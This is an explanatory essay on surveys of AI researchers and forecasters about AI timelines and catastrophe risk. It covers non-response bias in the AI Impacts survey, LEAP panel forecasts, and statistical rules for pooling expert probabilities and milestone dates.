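AI Impacts tries to get replies from people regardless of their opinions. In 2023 it described the topic in its invitation only as "the future of AI progress". It sent advance notice and at least four reminders, and offered $50 for a survey that took a median of 16 minutes. It had first offered the money to a random 5% of the addresses and not to another 5%. The group offered money replied at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

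The e-mails did not fully hide the survey's connection to AI risk, since they named the researchers' institutions and linked to earlier surveys, which cover the subject. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably more likely to take part, but argues that there are too few of them to affect the results much. Only 10.3% of respondents said that they had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

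Grace and colleagues also used public information to compare random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who didn't. People in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average person invited. These differences seem to have had little effect on the risk estimates. Seniority made little difference to people's answers, and the median probability given for extinction or similar disempowerment was 5% in both academia and industry. Women expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad, but only about one in ten of the researchers were women.

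Few people seem to have left the survey because its questions put them off. About 15% of those who opened it answered nothing, but they could see only the first three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the end.

AI Impacts' best evidence comes from respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of such machines. Their median was also 5%, and people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to answer a survey out of alarm about it.

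This is a convincing reply to the charge that activists produced the 5% median. It is a much weaker reply to the opposite worry, that researchers who find the whole subject silly don't take part. Such people have probably also thought little about it, so they would be missing from this subgroup too. For example, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus refused to take part in an earlier survey, reported in *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), and called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time".

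AI Impacts knows of a few refusals of this kind. A tiny informal poll suggested that they might account for 10% of non-respondents, though AI Impacts doubts that the figure is so high. In 2023, 10% of non-respondents would have been 8.5% of everyone invited. Of the respondents, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to an "extremely bad" outcome from HLMI. If that 8.5% would all have answered zero, and the other non-respondents would have answered like the respondents, the share among everyone invited would be 0.915 × 57.8%, or about 53%. The median would still be 5%, but only narrowly.

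A critic commenting on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, an online summary of the 2023 results, questioned whether the survey was worth roughly $138,000 in payments to respondents. The critic suggested instead inviting 4,000 randomly chosen researchers and offering them perhaps $100 each. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked in reply how large the bias might be.

The proposal is sound in principle, because if 60% of 4,000 people replied, the survey would have nearly as many answers as in 2023 and much less room for bias. But money alone may not get 60% to reply. A member of the survey team answered that an offer of $100 the year before had, if anything, lowered the response rate.

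AI Impacts also defends the 15% response rate by comparing it with other surveys. An analysis of 199 surveys found a median rate of 26%, but would predict only about 10% for an invitation list as long as ESPAI's. A similar survey of AI researchers in 2025 got 4%. These comparisons show that AI Impacts recruited people competently, but they provide no evidence about the opinions of the 85% who didn't reply.

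### A chosen panel

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, LEAP began with 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute decides who counts as an expert, whereas ESPAI's list is determined by the choice of venues. AI Impacts considers ESPAI's method more transparent, but unlike LEAP's panel, ESPAI's list contains hardly any economists or policy researchers. AI Impacts also draws a new sample for each round, while LEAP returns to the same people. LEAP's forecasts therefore can't shift just because a new group was invited, though they can shift if members drop out.

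The groups in LEAP agree more about the near future than about later years. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked them about METR's time horizons, which measure AI systems by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks they can complete. When the survey opened, the best system could do 1.5-hour software tasks with 80% success. The median forecasts for the end of 2026 were 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The median dates for when systems would complete tasks of eight hours or more were 2030 from experts, 2028 from superforecasters and 2037 from the public.

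Superforecasters were therefore a little more bullish than experts about AI's abilities, but far less worried about extinction. According to Grace and colleagues, the superforecasters' median probability in the 2022 XPT that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. AI experts gave 3%, and 15 specialists in existential risk gave 4.75%. A government that consulted only the AI experts could therefore get a risk estimate about eight times as high as one that consulted only the superforecasters.

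### What the experts need to know

The right expertise depends on the question. Machine learning researchers have an obvious advantage in forecasting whether AI could soon replicate a research paper. To forecast economic growth, they also have to judge how quickly firms will adopt the technology and what displaced workers will do.

Karger and colleagues separated these issues by asking for growth forecasts under fixed scenarios of AI progress. Without a scenario, the median forecast of annual US growth around 2050 was 2.5% among economists and 3.0% among AI experts. Under a scenario in which AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists' median rose to 3.5% and the AI experts' to 5.3%. Both groups were assuming the same AI progress, so the wider gap came from their views of the economy.

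The paper also finds that people disagree about long-run economic outcomes mostly because they expect different effects from very capable AI, and less because they disagree about how soon it will arrive. A finance ministry would therefore probably learn more from asking additional economists than additional AI researchers. It should still ask several AI researchers, because opinions differed more within each group than between groups.

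It is harder to say which profession is qualified to forecast human extinction from AI. A forecaster needs to know how AI systems might fail and how governments and armies would respond. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents may lack both general forecasting skill and knowledge of non-technical factors. Superforecasters have the forecasting skill, but they have mostly shown it on geopolitical questions with much shorter horizons. To forecast a rival country's progress in AI, it helps to know about its chip supply, companies and industrial policy, and publishing a paper at a machine learning conference is weak evidence that someone has any of this knowledge.

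### Working for an AI company

Employees of the leading AI companies know things that outsiders don't, such as what unreleased systems can do and which research has stalled. They also have an interest in the answer, because their employers need investors to believe that AI will soon be very valuable. Many people also find it hard to think badly of their own work.

In a 2024 Pew Research survey, 73% of AI experts expected AI to be good for jobs, compared with 23% of US adults. Pew's experts were people living in the US whose work relates to AI and who had written for or presented at an AI conference. PC Gamer's *'AI experts' disagree with the public about whether it's a good thing* makes fun of the result. Self-interest may explain some of the 50-point gap, and knowledge may too, but we can't tell from the two percentages how much each contributes.

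Having a stake in AI doesn't always make people more optimistic about it. The non-profit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes the first twelve interviews Palisade published. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction at about 50%, and DeepMind's Neel Nanda put it at 10% or more. Mary Phuong, also of DeepMind, invited viewers to be suspicious of her because the lab pays her.

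A high estimate of the risk from an AI company's employee could be an honest warning, but it could also be marketing, since it makes the product sound powerful. People who work on safety may have taken the job because they were already worried. Palisade acknowledges that its interviews don't show how common such views are in the companies, because it approached people through its own contacts and mainly those with something to say agreed.

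Excluding company staff would lose the best-informed respondents, so it makes more sense to report their answers separately and to ask them short-range questions that can be scored. ESPAI's identical medians for industry and academia are mildly reassuring, but its "industry" group includes every company that employs AI researchers, and most of these are not building the most advanced systems.

### Asia and China

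In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 rounds of ESPAI, respondents with undergraduate degrees from Asia expected HLMI significantly earlier than those with degrees from North America. In 2023 they expected it 11 years earlier than all other respondents combined. Their median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 10%, compared with 5% for both Europeans and North Americans.

The 2019 survey also found that researchers educated in Asia expected human-level AI sooner, in 49% less time than those educated in North America. However, in a statistical model that also included the form of the question, only the form had a significant effect, so this confirmation is weaker than the 49% difference suggests.

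None of this measures the opinions of researchers working in China, because "Asia" here covers many countries and refers to where people took their first degree. An engineer who took a first degree in Beijing and now works in California counts as Asian.

Researchers in China receive ESPAI invitations if they publish at the six venues, but the 2023 paper breaks down location only by continent, so readers can't tell how many people in China replied. People in Asia were 84% as likely to reply as the average person invited. In some countries respondents could take the $50 only as a charity donation, a weaker incentive. The survey misses anyone at a Chinese company or military institute who doesn't publish at these venues.

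The Chicago Fed's panel is even more Western. About 95% of its economists came from Europe or North America, and its AI policy experts came from US-based organisations. The expert consensus that a Western government reads may therefore reflect the views of few people with first-hand experience of AI development in China, which is a particular weakness if the forecast is about China.

A survey to fill this gap would have to select people by where they work now, and would probably need a Chinese-language questionnaire. Respondents would also have to trust its promise of anonymity, since some might hesitate to tell a foreign organisation how their country's AI research is going.

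### Reweighting

When researchers know that a group is underrepresented, they can give its members more weight. Each person's weight is their group's share of the invitation list divided by its share of the respondents. In the Chicago Fed survey, North Americans were 55% of the economists on the list but 35% of those who took part, so each would get a weight of 55/35, or about 1.6. Europeans were 41% of the list and 60% of participants, so each would get about 0.7.

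Karger and colleagues weighted their economists' responses by continent and experience together, because the economists who replied were also more junior than those invited. The weighting lowered the forecasts of economic growth somewhat and made the forecasts of labor-force participation more extreme, but the changes were well within the uncertainty of the results.

A similar correction to ESPAI would hardly change its dates. About 39% of the respondents in the 2023 breakdown by region had studied in Asia. If they were 84% as likely to reply as the average, their true share would be about 46%. Their forecasts are 11 years earlier, so raising their share by seven percentage points would bring the 2047 date for HLMI forward by less than a year.

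But weighting works only for characteristics that researchers can observe in people who didn't reply. In the invented survey above, if every region, age group and type of employer had the same share of worried researchers, the respondents would match the invitation list on all three characteristics. Every weight would equal 1, and the median would stay at 10% instead of the true 5%. Weighting by worry would fix the problem, but nobody knows how worried the non-respondents are.

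The only direct way to find out whether non-respondents hold different views is to get answers from some of them. Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of their groups and urged them by personal e-mail to reply. Three did, and all three expected HLMI earlier than the average for their group. If sceptics were the ones not responding, one would expect later dates, but the other 25 still didn't answer. Asking a few hundred of ESPAI's non-respondents a single question about risk, and persisting until most of them answered, would settle more of the dispute than surveying another thousand volunteers.

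## Combining probabilities of a single event

Suppose five experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe by some fixed date at 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 60%. An analyst can combine these answers into 15.6%, 5% or 1.9%, depending on the rule used, and each rule has serious defenders. The right rule depends mostly on why the experts disagree.

### Five rules

In the formulas below, p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities from n respondents, and o₁ to oₙ are the corresponding odds, p/(1−p).

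The linear pool is the weighted arithmetic mean:

P = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ, with weights that add up to 1.

The equally weighted average of the five answers is 15.6%. This is exactly right if one of the five experts is correct and the analyst has no idea which. It is less convincing if all five are estimating the same value with some error, because errors in percentage points don't cancel out near 0%. When the best estimate is 1%, an expert can be at most one point too low but up to 99 points too high.

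The median of the five answers is 5%. (With an even number of answers, the median is the average of the middle two.) The median works well if experts are as likely to overestimate as to underestimate, however large their errors. But an expert with strong evidence for 60% has no more influence on the median than one who says 11%.

For a trimmed mean, the analyst drops the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the other n − 2k. With k = 1, the result is (2 + 5 + 10)/3, or 5.7%. Trimming makes sense if the extreme answers come from typing errors or misread questions. If they come from people who know something the others don't, trimming throws away the most useful answers.

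The geometric mean of odds is

O = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), which converts back to P = O/(1 + O).

Averaging the logarithms of the odds (log odds) gives the same result, which is 6.6% for the five experts. The rule suits experts who have read much the same evidence and whose errors are proportional, so that they are as likely to state double the correct odds as half.

The extremized log-odds average adds two quantities, a prior and a factor a:

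L = L₀ + a(L̄ − L₀).

L̄ is the average of the experts' log odds, and L₀ is the log odds of the prior, the probability that someone would give without any of the experts' evidence. If the factor a is 1, the result is the geometric mean of odds. A larger factor moves the aggregate further from the prior. The rule assumes that each respondent has evidence that the others lack. With a prior of 50%, L₀ is zero and the rule multiplies the average log odds by a. A factor of 1.5 then lowers the five experts' aggregate from 6.6% to 1.9%.

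| Rule | Original answers | 1% becomes 0.01% | 60% becomes 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 15.6% | 15.4% | 21.6% |
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Trimmed mean | 5.7% | 5.7% | 5.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.6% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| Extremized, a = 1.5, prior 50% | 1.9% | 0.5% | 3.1% |

The mean depends heavily on the highest answer and hardly at all on whether the lowest is 1% or 0.01%. The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to both the highest and lowest answers, and it falls from 6.6% to 2.7% when the lowest changes from 1% to 0.01%. That fall may be appropriate if the most sceptical expert has good grounds for saying 0.01%. But she may only mean "very unlikely", and the XPT experiment on percentages and "1 in X" answers suggests that the small probabilities people give can change by several orders of magnitude with the form of the question. Much of that instability would then affect the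 geometric mean of odds.

### Answers of exactly 0% or 100%

If one expert answers 0%, the geometric mean of odds gives a combined probability of 0% whatever the others answer, because 0% has odds of zero and makes the whole product zero. An answer of 100% has infinite odds, so it makes the combined probability 100%. If a panel has both answers, the formula gives no result. The other averages can handle these answers. If the 1% in the example becomes 0%, the mean is 15.4%, the median 5% and the trimmed mean 5.7%.

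Most people who answer 0% probably don't mean that the event is impossible, so analysts who work with odds replace 0% and 100% with slightly less extreme values. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar (2016), in *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity*, used 0.1% and 99.9%. The choice of replacement can greatly change the aggregate. If the lowest of the five answers is 0%, the aggregate is 6.6% when that answer is replaced with 1%, 4.3% with 0.1%, and 1.1% with one in a million. A survey could avoid much of this problem by accepting decimals and asking anyone who enters 0% whether they mean it literally.

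### Extremizing and shared evidence

Three advisers each tell a minister that an event is 70% likely. If they have all read the same report and nothing else, their agreement adds no new evidence, and the minister should stay at 70%.

Now suppose that each adviser has separate evidence, independent of the others' given the outcome, and that all three started from a prior of 50%. An answer of 70% has odds of 7/3, so each adviser's evidence has multiplied the prior odds of 1 by 7/3. Together, the three pieces of evidence multiply the prior odds by (7/3)³, or about 12.7, which gives a probability of 12.7/13.7, or about 93%. Averaging cannot produce this number, because an average always lies between the lowest and highest answers.

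The result depends on the prior. Each adviser's odds already include the prior odds o₀, so the product of all three includes them three times, and the minister has to divide two of them out:

combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × o₃) / o₀².

| Prior | Three advisers at 70%, independent evidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 99.9% |
| 30% | 98.6% |
| 50% | 92.7% |
| 70% | 70% |
| 90% | 13.6% |

If the prior is 90%, an adviser who now says 70% has found evidence against the event, and three independent pieces of evidence this strong make the event unlikely. "Extreme" therefore means far from the prior, and moving away from the prior can mean moving away from the nearest end of the scale.

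The formula is the extremized log-odds average with a equal to the number of advisers, whereas advisers who share all their evidence need a factor of 1. For cases in between, Satopää and colleagues model the evidence as a pool from which each forecaster sees a part. If N forecasters see equally large parts, and any two of them have a proportion λ of their evidence in common, the factor depends on

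γ = N / (1 + (N − 1)λ).

When each forecaster sees only a small part of the pool, the factor is close to γ. If the three advisers share half their evidence, γ is 1.5 and their 70% becomes about 78%. The model's scale differs slightly from log odds, but the results are similar.

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, explain why real forecasts might need this correction. A sensible forecaster who knows she is missing information moves her answer towards 50%. If everyone does this, the average is too cautious, because the group has more information than any one member. The median and the average log odds are too cautious for the same reason.

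Their second reason applies mainly to the mean. Near 0% or 100%, random errors have more room on one side than the other, so they pull the mean towards 50%. Suppose the best estimate of a risk is 1%, and half of a panel puts the odds ten times too high and half ten times too low. Their answers are about 9.2% and 0.1%. The errors in the odds balance, so the geometric mean of odds is exactly 1%, but the mean of the probabilities is 4.6%. Random error alone can therefore make the mean several times too high for rare events.

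To correct the mean or the median, Baron and colleagues use the transformation

t(p) = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

which multiplies the log odds by a. With a factor of 2.5, for example, 70% becomes 89%. They suggest finding the best factor for the mean and for the median separately. The median needs correcting only for missing information, so the difference between the two factors indicates how much of the problem comes from random error.

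### Properties and guarantees

By the 1980s, researchers had proposed so many rules for combining probabilities that *Combining Probability Distributions* (Genest and Zidek, 1986) organised its review by type of rule. One approach is to list the properties a good rule should have and work out which rules have them, though no rule has them all.

The linear pool gives an event the same probability whether or not an analyst splits it into separate outcomes. Suppose one expert gives 20% to a catastrophe from misuse of AI and 1% to one from loss of control, while another gives 1% and 20%. If the two events are mutually exclusive, both experts put the total risk at 21%, and so does the linear pool. The logarithmic pool extends the geometric mean of odds to any number of outcomes. It takes the geometric mean of the experts' probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to 1.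 Applied to misuse, loss of control and no catastrophe, it gives a total risk of only 10%, about half of what both experts believe. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) cites a proof that linear pooling is the only rule that matches the experts when they all agree and makes the aggregate for each event depend only on their probabilities for that event.

The logarithmic pool has a different advantage, called external Bayesianity. If all the experts learn the same new fact, agree on how strongly it favours each outcome and update correctly, the analyst gets the same result whether they pool the answers before or after the update. Suppose a new test result is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The geometric mean of odds for the five experts rises from 6.6% to 22% in either order. With the linear pool, updating the 15.6% average gives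 43%, but averaging the five updated answers gives 29%.

This behaviour of the linear pool can be defended. The expert who said 60% expected such a result more than the others did, so the result is some evidence that she was right. Updating the mean itself gives her more influence, which is why it leads to the higher figure. External Bayesianity is therefore an advantage only for an analyst who wants to keep the experts' weights fixed regardless of the evidence.

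A further problem for the linear pool is underconfidence. According to Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, any non-trivial weighted average of two or more different calibrated forecasts is itself uncalibrated, and not sharp enough. An example from Satopää and colleagues shows how this happens. Someone picks a coin at random from a basket that contains one fair coin and one with two heads. Two forecasters each see a separate flip of the chosen coin and give the probability that it has two heads. A forecaster who sees heads should say 2/3, and one who sees tails should say 0. Both are perfectly calibrated. But when both see heads, their average is 2/3 although the true chance is 4/5, and when one sees heads and the other tails, it is 1/3 although the coin must be fair. The average is too close to 50% in both cases. (In the second case the forecaster who says 0%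 really does know the answer, and the geometric mean of odds rightly lets her overrule the other.)

Ranjan and Gneiting propose correcting the average with a curve fitted to past forecasts and their outcomes. Such a curve can be fitted for rain but not for a catastrophe that has never happened.

However the experts' evidence overlaps, the mean is guaranteed a better Brier score than the average of the experts' own scores. The improvement equals the variance of their answers, which is 0.050 for the five experts, whether or not the catastrophe occurs. The logarithmic pool has a similar guarantee under the logarithmic score, which penalizes a forecaster by minus the logarithm of the probability she gave to the actual outcome. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* generalizes this by matching each proper scoring rule with its own pooling rule.

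Neyman and Roughgarden ask how well an analyst can do without knowing who knows what. Sometimes the answer is not at all. For example, two experts might each see one random digit, 0 or 1, when the event happens only if the digits differ. Both must say 50%, although together they know the outcome, and no rule can recover it from their answers. The paper therefore assumes that experts' evidence has diminishing returns, so that each new piece adds less when others are already known. It then finds how much of the possible improvement over the prior, measured by squared error, each rule secures in the worst case:

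| Experts | Pick one at random | Mean | Mean, extremized from a known prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 3 | 33% | 52% | 60% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

These are guaranteed minimums, so typical results may be much better. An analyst who doesn't know the prior cannot guarantee much more than the mean does. One who knows the prior can do better by moving the mean away from it by a factor of

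d = k(√(3k² − 3k + 1) − 2) / (k² − k − 1),

where k is the number of experts. The factor is 1.29 for two experts and 1.53 for five, and it approaches √3, or about 1.73, for very large panels.

The theorem covers forecasts of any quantity, and the factor multiplies the difference between the experts' mean and the prior, measured in probability rather than log odds. With a prior of 5%, the five experts' mean of 15.6% becomes 21.2%. With a prior of 50%, it becomes −2.6%, which can't be a probability. Applying the same factor to log odds avoids this, but the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover that version.

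The modest size of the factor makes sense because, when the overlap in experts' evidence is unknown, extremizing too little is much safer than extremizing too much. In one of the paper's examples, five experts have either independent evidence or the same evidence. The best factor is 5 in the first case and 1 in the second. An analyst who uses 1 when the evidence is independent still gets 36% of the possible improvement. One who uses 5 when the evidence is shared has an expected squared error 16 times that of someone who ignored the experts and reported the prior.

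### Evidence from forecasting tournaments

Most of the practical evidence for extremizing comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that recruited thousands of volunteers to forecast world events in a tournament run by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Baron and colleagues report that extremizing factors above 1 improved the Brier scores of the project's aggregates. They were surprised that the median improved as well as the mean, because random error at the ends of the scale couldn't explain the median's improvement. This led them to the idea of missing information.

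Satopää and colleagues tested four rules on forecasts by 44 superforecasters from the tournament's second year. The questions covered 123 events, such as whether France would withdraw at least 500 troops from Mali by April 2013, and 23 occurred. Each event had between 17 and 34 forecasts. A benchmark forecast of 18.7% for every event, the overall frequency, would have had a Brier score of 0.152. The plain mean did worst of the four rules. The average log odds and a close variant did better, with almost identical scores. The rule based on overlapping evidence, which extremizes whenever the forecasts differ, had the lowest score and was the best calibrated.

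This rule estimated the overlap from the forecasts alone, one event at a time, so the researchers could not have tuned it to the outcomes. This is an advantage over other methods, which need a factor chosen from past results. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts*, a post about these methods, warns that this free parameter is a reason for scepticism. But the test was small, with 123 events, of which 23 occurred, and the researchers present it as a demonstration rather than a thorough evaluation.

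The project's results also show when to extremize less. Satopää and colleagues note that the average forecast of a team of superforecasters often needs little or no extremizing, which they attribute to the members knowing a lot and sharing what they know. Baron and colleagues later found cases in which the best extremizing factor was below 1, presumably because the original answers were much too extreme. *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) is also about the possible need to make an average less extreme.

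### Rare and distant AI events

These results probably don't carry over to forecasts of an AI catastrophe. Researchers who publish at the same venues read many of the same papers, use the same systems and know the same arguments about risk. If any two of them share 80% of their evidence (λ = 0.8), γ is 1.19 for five experts and 1.25 for a thousand. γ can't exceed 1/λ however large the panel is, so a survey of thousands of similar people justifies hardly more extremizing than a small panel. A panel that includes economists, security analysts and AI researchers would probably share less evidence, so extremizing would make more sense for it.

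The prior is an even bigger difficulty. The model of Satopää and colleagues has a prior of 50%, and Baron and colleagues assume that forecasters shade their answers towards 50%. This worked on the tournament's questions, but few people would call 50% the natural starting point for a catastrophe without precedent. The choice affects even the direction of the adjustment. The geometric mean of odds for the five experts is 6.6%, and extremizing changes it as follows:

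| Prior | Factor 1.19 | Factor 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.1% | 1.9% |
| 5% | 7.0% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 9.3% | 15.9% |

With a factor of 1.5, an analyst could make the estimated risk eight times as high by changing the prior from 50% to 1%, without consulting any more experts. The smaller factor reduces this difference but doesn't remove it.

There are also no outcomes from which to learn the right factor. A factor learned from short-range AI questions would help somewhat, but experts could be too cautious about next year's benchmark scores and overconfident about the next 50 years. Satopää and colleagues expect difficult problems to need less extremizing. An official should therefore be wary of any extremized figure for a long-range AI risk, unless the plain average appears next to it and the analyst has justified both the prior and the factor.

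### Choosing a rule for a decision

Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 billion and a government could prevent it for $10 billion. If the only aim is to minimize expected loss, the government should pay when the probability is above 10%. The five experts' probabilities imply expected losses of $1 billion, $2 billion, $5 billion, $10 billion and $60 billion, which average $15.6 billion. The government should therefore pay if it uses the mean probability, but not if it uses the median or the geometric mean of odds.

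The case for the mean is strongest when the experts hold incompatible views and one of them may be right. If one engineer says that a bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing today and another says one in a million, someone with no idea which to believe should put the chance at 25%, the mean, and stay off the bridge. The geometric mean of odds is only 0.1%. *Average probabilities, not log odds* gives a milder example, in which one expert says 1% and the other 10%. The mean is then 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%.

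Defenders of log odds can reply that calculating expected loss requires the most accurate probability available, and that log odds did better than the mean in the tournament data. If the 60% comes only from misreading evidence that all five experts share, the mean of 15.6% overstates the danger. This objection is good when disagreement is mostly noise. But much of the disagreement about AI catastrophe seems to be about how advanced AI would behave and whether people could control it, so the bridge is probably the closer comparison. In that case, the mean is the better starting point for expected loss.

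An analyst who uses the mean should check how much it depends on a few answers. Without the expert who said 60%, the mean is 4.5%, well below the 10% threshold. The case for spending $10 billion depends on one expert's answer, so the government should find out her reasons before it decides. In a large survey, the analyst can recalculate the mean without the highest few percent of answers.

Other uses depend on what a typical expert thinks. A minister may need to tell parliament how worried the field is, or an agency may want to know whether its own estimate is unusual. The median is suitable for these uses and should be reported with the quartiles, which are 2% and 10% for the five experts. In the 2024 ESPAI, the median probability of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment was 10%, which describes the typical respondent. The mean was 18.3%, which would be used to calculate expected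 loss if every respondent were given equal weight.

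## Combining estimates of when a milestone will arrive

Each respondent's forecast of when a milestone will arrive is a cumulative probability curve, but ESPAI collects only three points on it. An analyst has to estimate the rest of each curve before combining them, and then average either the respondents' probabilities for each year or their years for each probability. This choice can move the combined forecast by decades.

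### Drawing a curve through three answers

Suppose a researcher in 2023 gives a milestone a 10% chance of arriving within 10 years, 50% within 20 years and 90% within 150 years. She thinks that current methods will probably work, but that the milestone could take a very long time if they don't. (Her answers are invented.)

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each respondent's answers. This is a family of smooth curves in which the probability that the milestone has arrived after t years is

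F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) ∫₀^(t/θ) xᵏ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx.

The number k sets the shape of the curve, θ stretches it along the time axis, and the constant Γ(k) makes it level off at 100%. Half of the respondents give years and half give probabilities. The researchers can't average the two directly, so they need full curves.

With two adjustable numbers, an analyst can make the curve pass through two points, but it will pass through a third only by luck. The gamma curve through this researcher's first two answers reaches 90% after 35 years, not 150. The analyst therefore needs a rule for choosing the least bad misfit. If p is an answer and q is the curve's value at the same point, two candidates are

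- squared error: (p − q)²
- log loss: −[p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)]

In both cases the analyst adds up the three penalties and picks the curve with the smallest total. The results for this researcher are very different:

| | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Within 150 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Gamma curve, squared error | 10% | 50% | almost 100% |
| Gamma curve, log loss | about 21% | about 35% | about 92% |

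Under squared error, replacing her 90% with 100% adds only 0.1², or 0.01, to the loss, and any gamma curve that fit the 90% would add more than that at the other two points. Log loss grows without limit as the curve approaches 100%, so a curve fitted with it has to reflect some of her doubt about the distant future, but that curve misstates both of her nearer forecasts.

The ESPAI researchers used squared error to fit the responses. Tom Adamczewski, who reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts in 2024, thinks this was a mistake, because a gap of a few percentage points reflects a much larger difference in belief near 0% or 100% than near 50%. In one response, the fit changed a 90% chance within 150 years to 99.98%, which multiplies the odds by 777. He estimates that squared error fits more than 15% of the responses extremely badly. When an answer has no effect on the fit, it is always the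 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% one.

Adamczewski's solution is a more flexible type of curve that passes through all three points. The mathematics behind it is proprietary, though he has published the fitted curves and his code. The type of curve and the fitting rule make little difference to the group result, probably because most of the original fits were acceptable. Adamczewski says he still doesn't fully understand why the effect is so small.

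### Averaging probabilities or averaging years

Expert A is sure that a milestone will arrive between 2028 and 2032, and expert B is sure it will arrive between 2052 and 2088. Each considers every date in their range equally likely, so their medians are 2030 and 2070.

An analyst can combine two experts' probability curves for a milestone's arrival vertically, by averaging the two probabilities for each year, or horizontally, by averaging the two years for each probability. The horizontal method is also called quantile averaging, because the year in which a curve reaches a given probability is a quantile.

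| Probability of arrival | Expert A | Expert B | Averaging probabilities | Averaging years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2029 | 2061 | 2030 | 2045 |
| 50% | 2030 | 2070 | 2032 to 2052 | 2050 |
| 75% | 2031 | 2079 | 2070 | 2055 |

Averaging probabilities gives a curve that climbs to 50% by 2032, stays flat for 20 years because neither expert assigns any probability to that period, and then climbs again. Averaging years gives a single steady climb from 2040 to 2060. Both curves have a mean date of 2050, but the middle half of the probability spans 40 years in the first and ten in the second.

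Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler (2013), in *Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, show that this holds in general: the two methods always agree on the mean, and averaging quantiles always gives the lower variance. The reason is that averaging probabilities keeps the disagreement between experts as part of the uncertainty:

variance of the combined curve = average of the experts' variances + variance of their mean dates.

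In the example this is about 55 + 400, so the standard deviation is about 21 years. Averaging years removes the second term. The resulting standard deviation can't exceed the average of the experts' own standard deviations, about six years here.

As with single probabilities, the better choice depends on why the experts disagree. If the gap between their dates is mostly noise, a forecaster has good reason to remove it. Taylor and Meng list the extra spread as a limitation of the linear pool and mention trimming the most extreme forecasts as another way to control it.

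Cooke (2022), in *Averaging Quantiles, Variance Shrinkage, and Overconfidence*, tested the narrower curves on data from 49 studies of expert judgment. Quantile averaging gave the most precise forecasts of the three methods he compared, but they were less statistically accurate. In 28 of the 49 studies, a test at the 5% level would reject the hypothesis that the method's probabilities were accurate. Accurate probabilities would normally be rejected in about two or three.

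For AI milestones, averaging probabilities seems safer than averaging years. Experts A and B hold different theories of AI progress, and averaging their years produces a forecast that fits neither theory. It puts 60% of the probability between 2040 and 2052, when both experts say the milestone won't arrive. It also gives a 0% chance of arrival by 2040, although expert A is certain the milestone will arrive by then. A government that relied on this forecast would not prepare for the milestone to arrive in the 2030s.

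### Respondents who say "never"

Averaging years has a more basic problem in ESPAI, which recorded "never" as 100 million years. In the 2023 data, the mean answer for a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70 years. Fewer than one in a hundred respondents answering "never" would be enough to produce that mean, and it would be ten times larger if ESPAI had used a billion years instead.

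Averaging probabilities avoids this problem. Someone who thinks that a milestone will never arrive contributes 0% to every year, whatever number the researchers enter for "never". Grace and colleagues confirm that their results were insensitive to that number. Leaving these respondents out would add an unstated condition to the forecast, that the milestone eventually arrives. If 10% of a panel say "never" and the others average 50% by 2047, the panel's probability is 45%, and leaving out the 10% would raise it to 50%.

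However, "never" doesn't always mean 0%. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 10% chance within 30 years and a 50% chance within 100, and says that the probability will never reach 90%. Her curve should level off between 50% and 90%. But every gamma curve eventually approaches 100%, and the one that fits her first two answers passes 90% after about 240 years. If the curve is fitted using squared error, failing to match her "never" adds at most 0.01 to the error.

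A better method would be to ask each respondent for the chance that the milestone ever arrives, and then for dates assuming it does. Multiplying that chance by the distribution of dates gives a cumulative probability curve that levels off at the chance the milestone ever arrives. LEAP's AGI question already has this form. ESPAI could add the first question without changing its existing ones.

### The 2024 reanalysis

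In the original analysis, the group curve is the mean of the respondents' probabilities for each year, with separate curves for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and FAOL. Adamczewski merged the two questions with equal weight and took the median instead of the mean. The table shows how much the dates changed:

| Curve from the 2023 data | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, HLMI | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
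| Original, FAOL | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Reanalysis, both questions | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His table gives 2110 for the original FAOL median. The published figure is 2116.)

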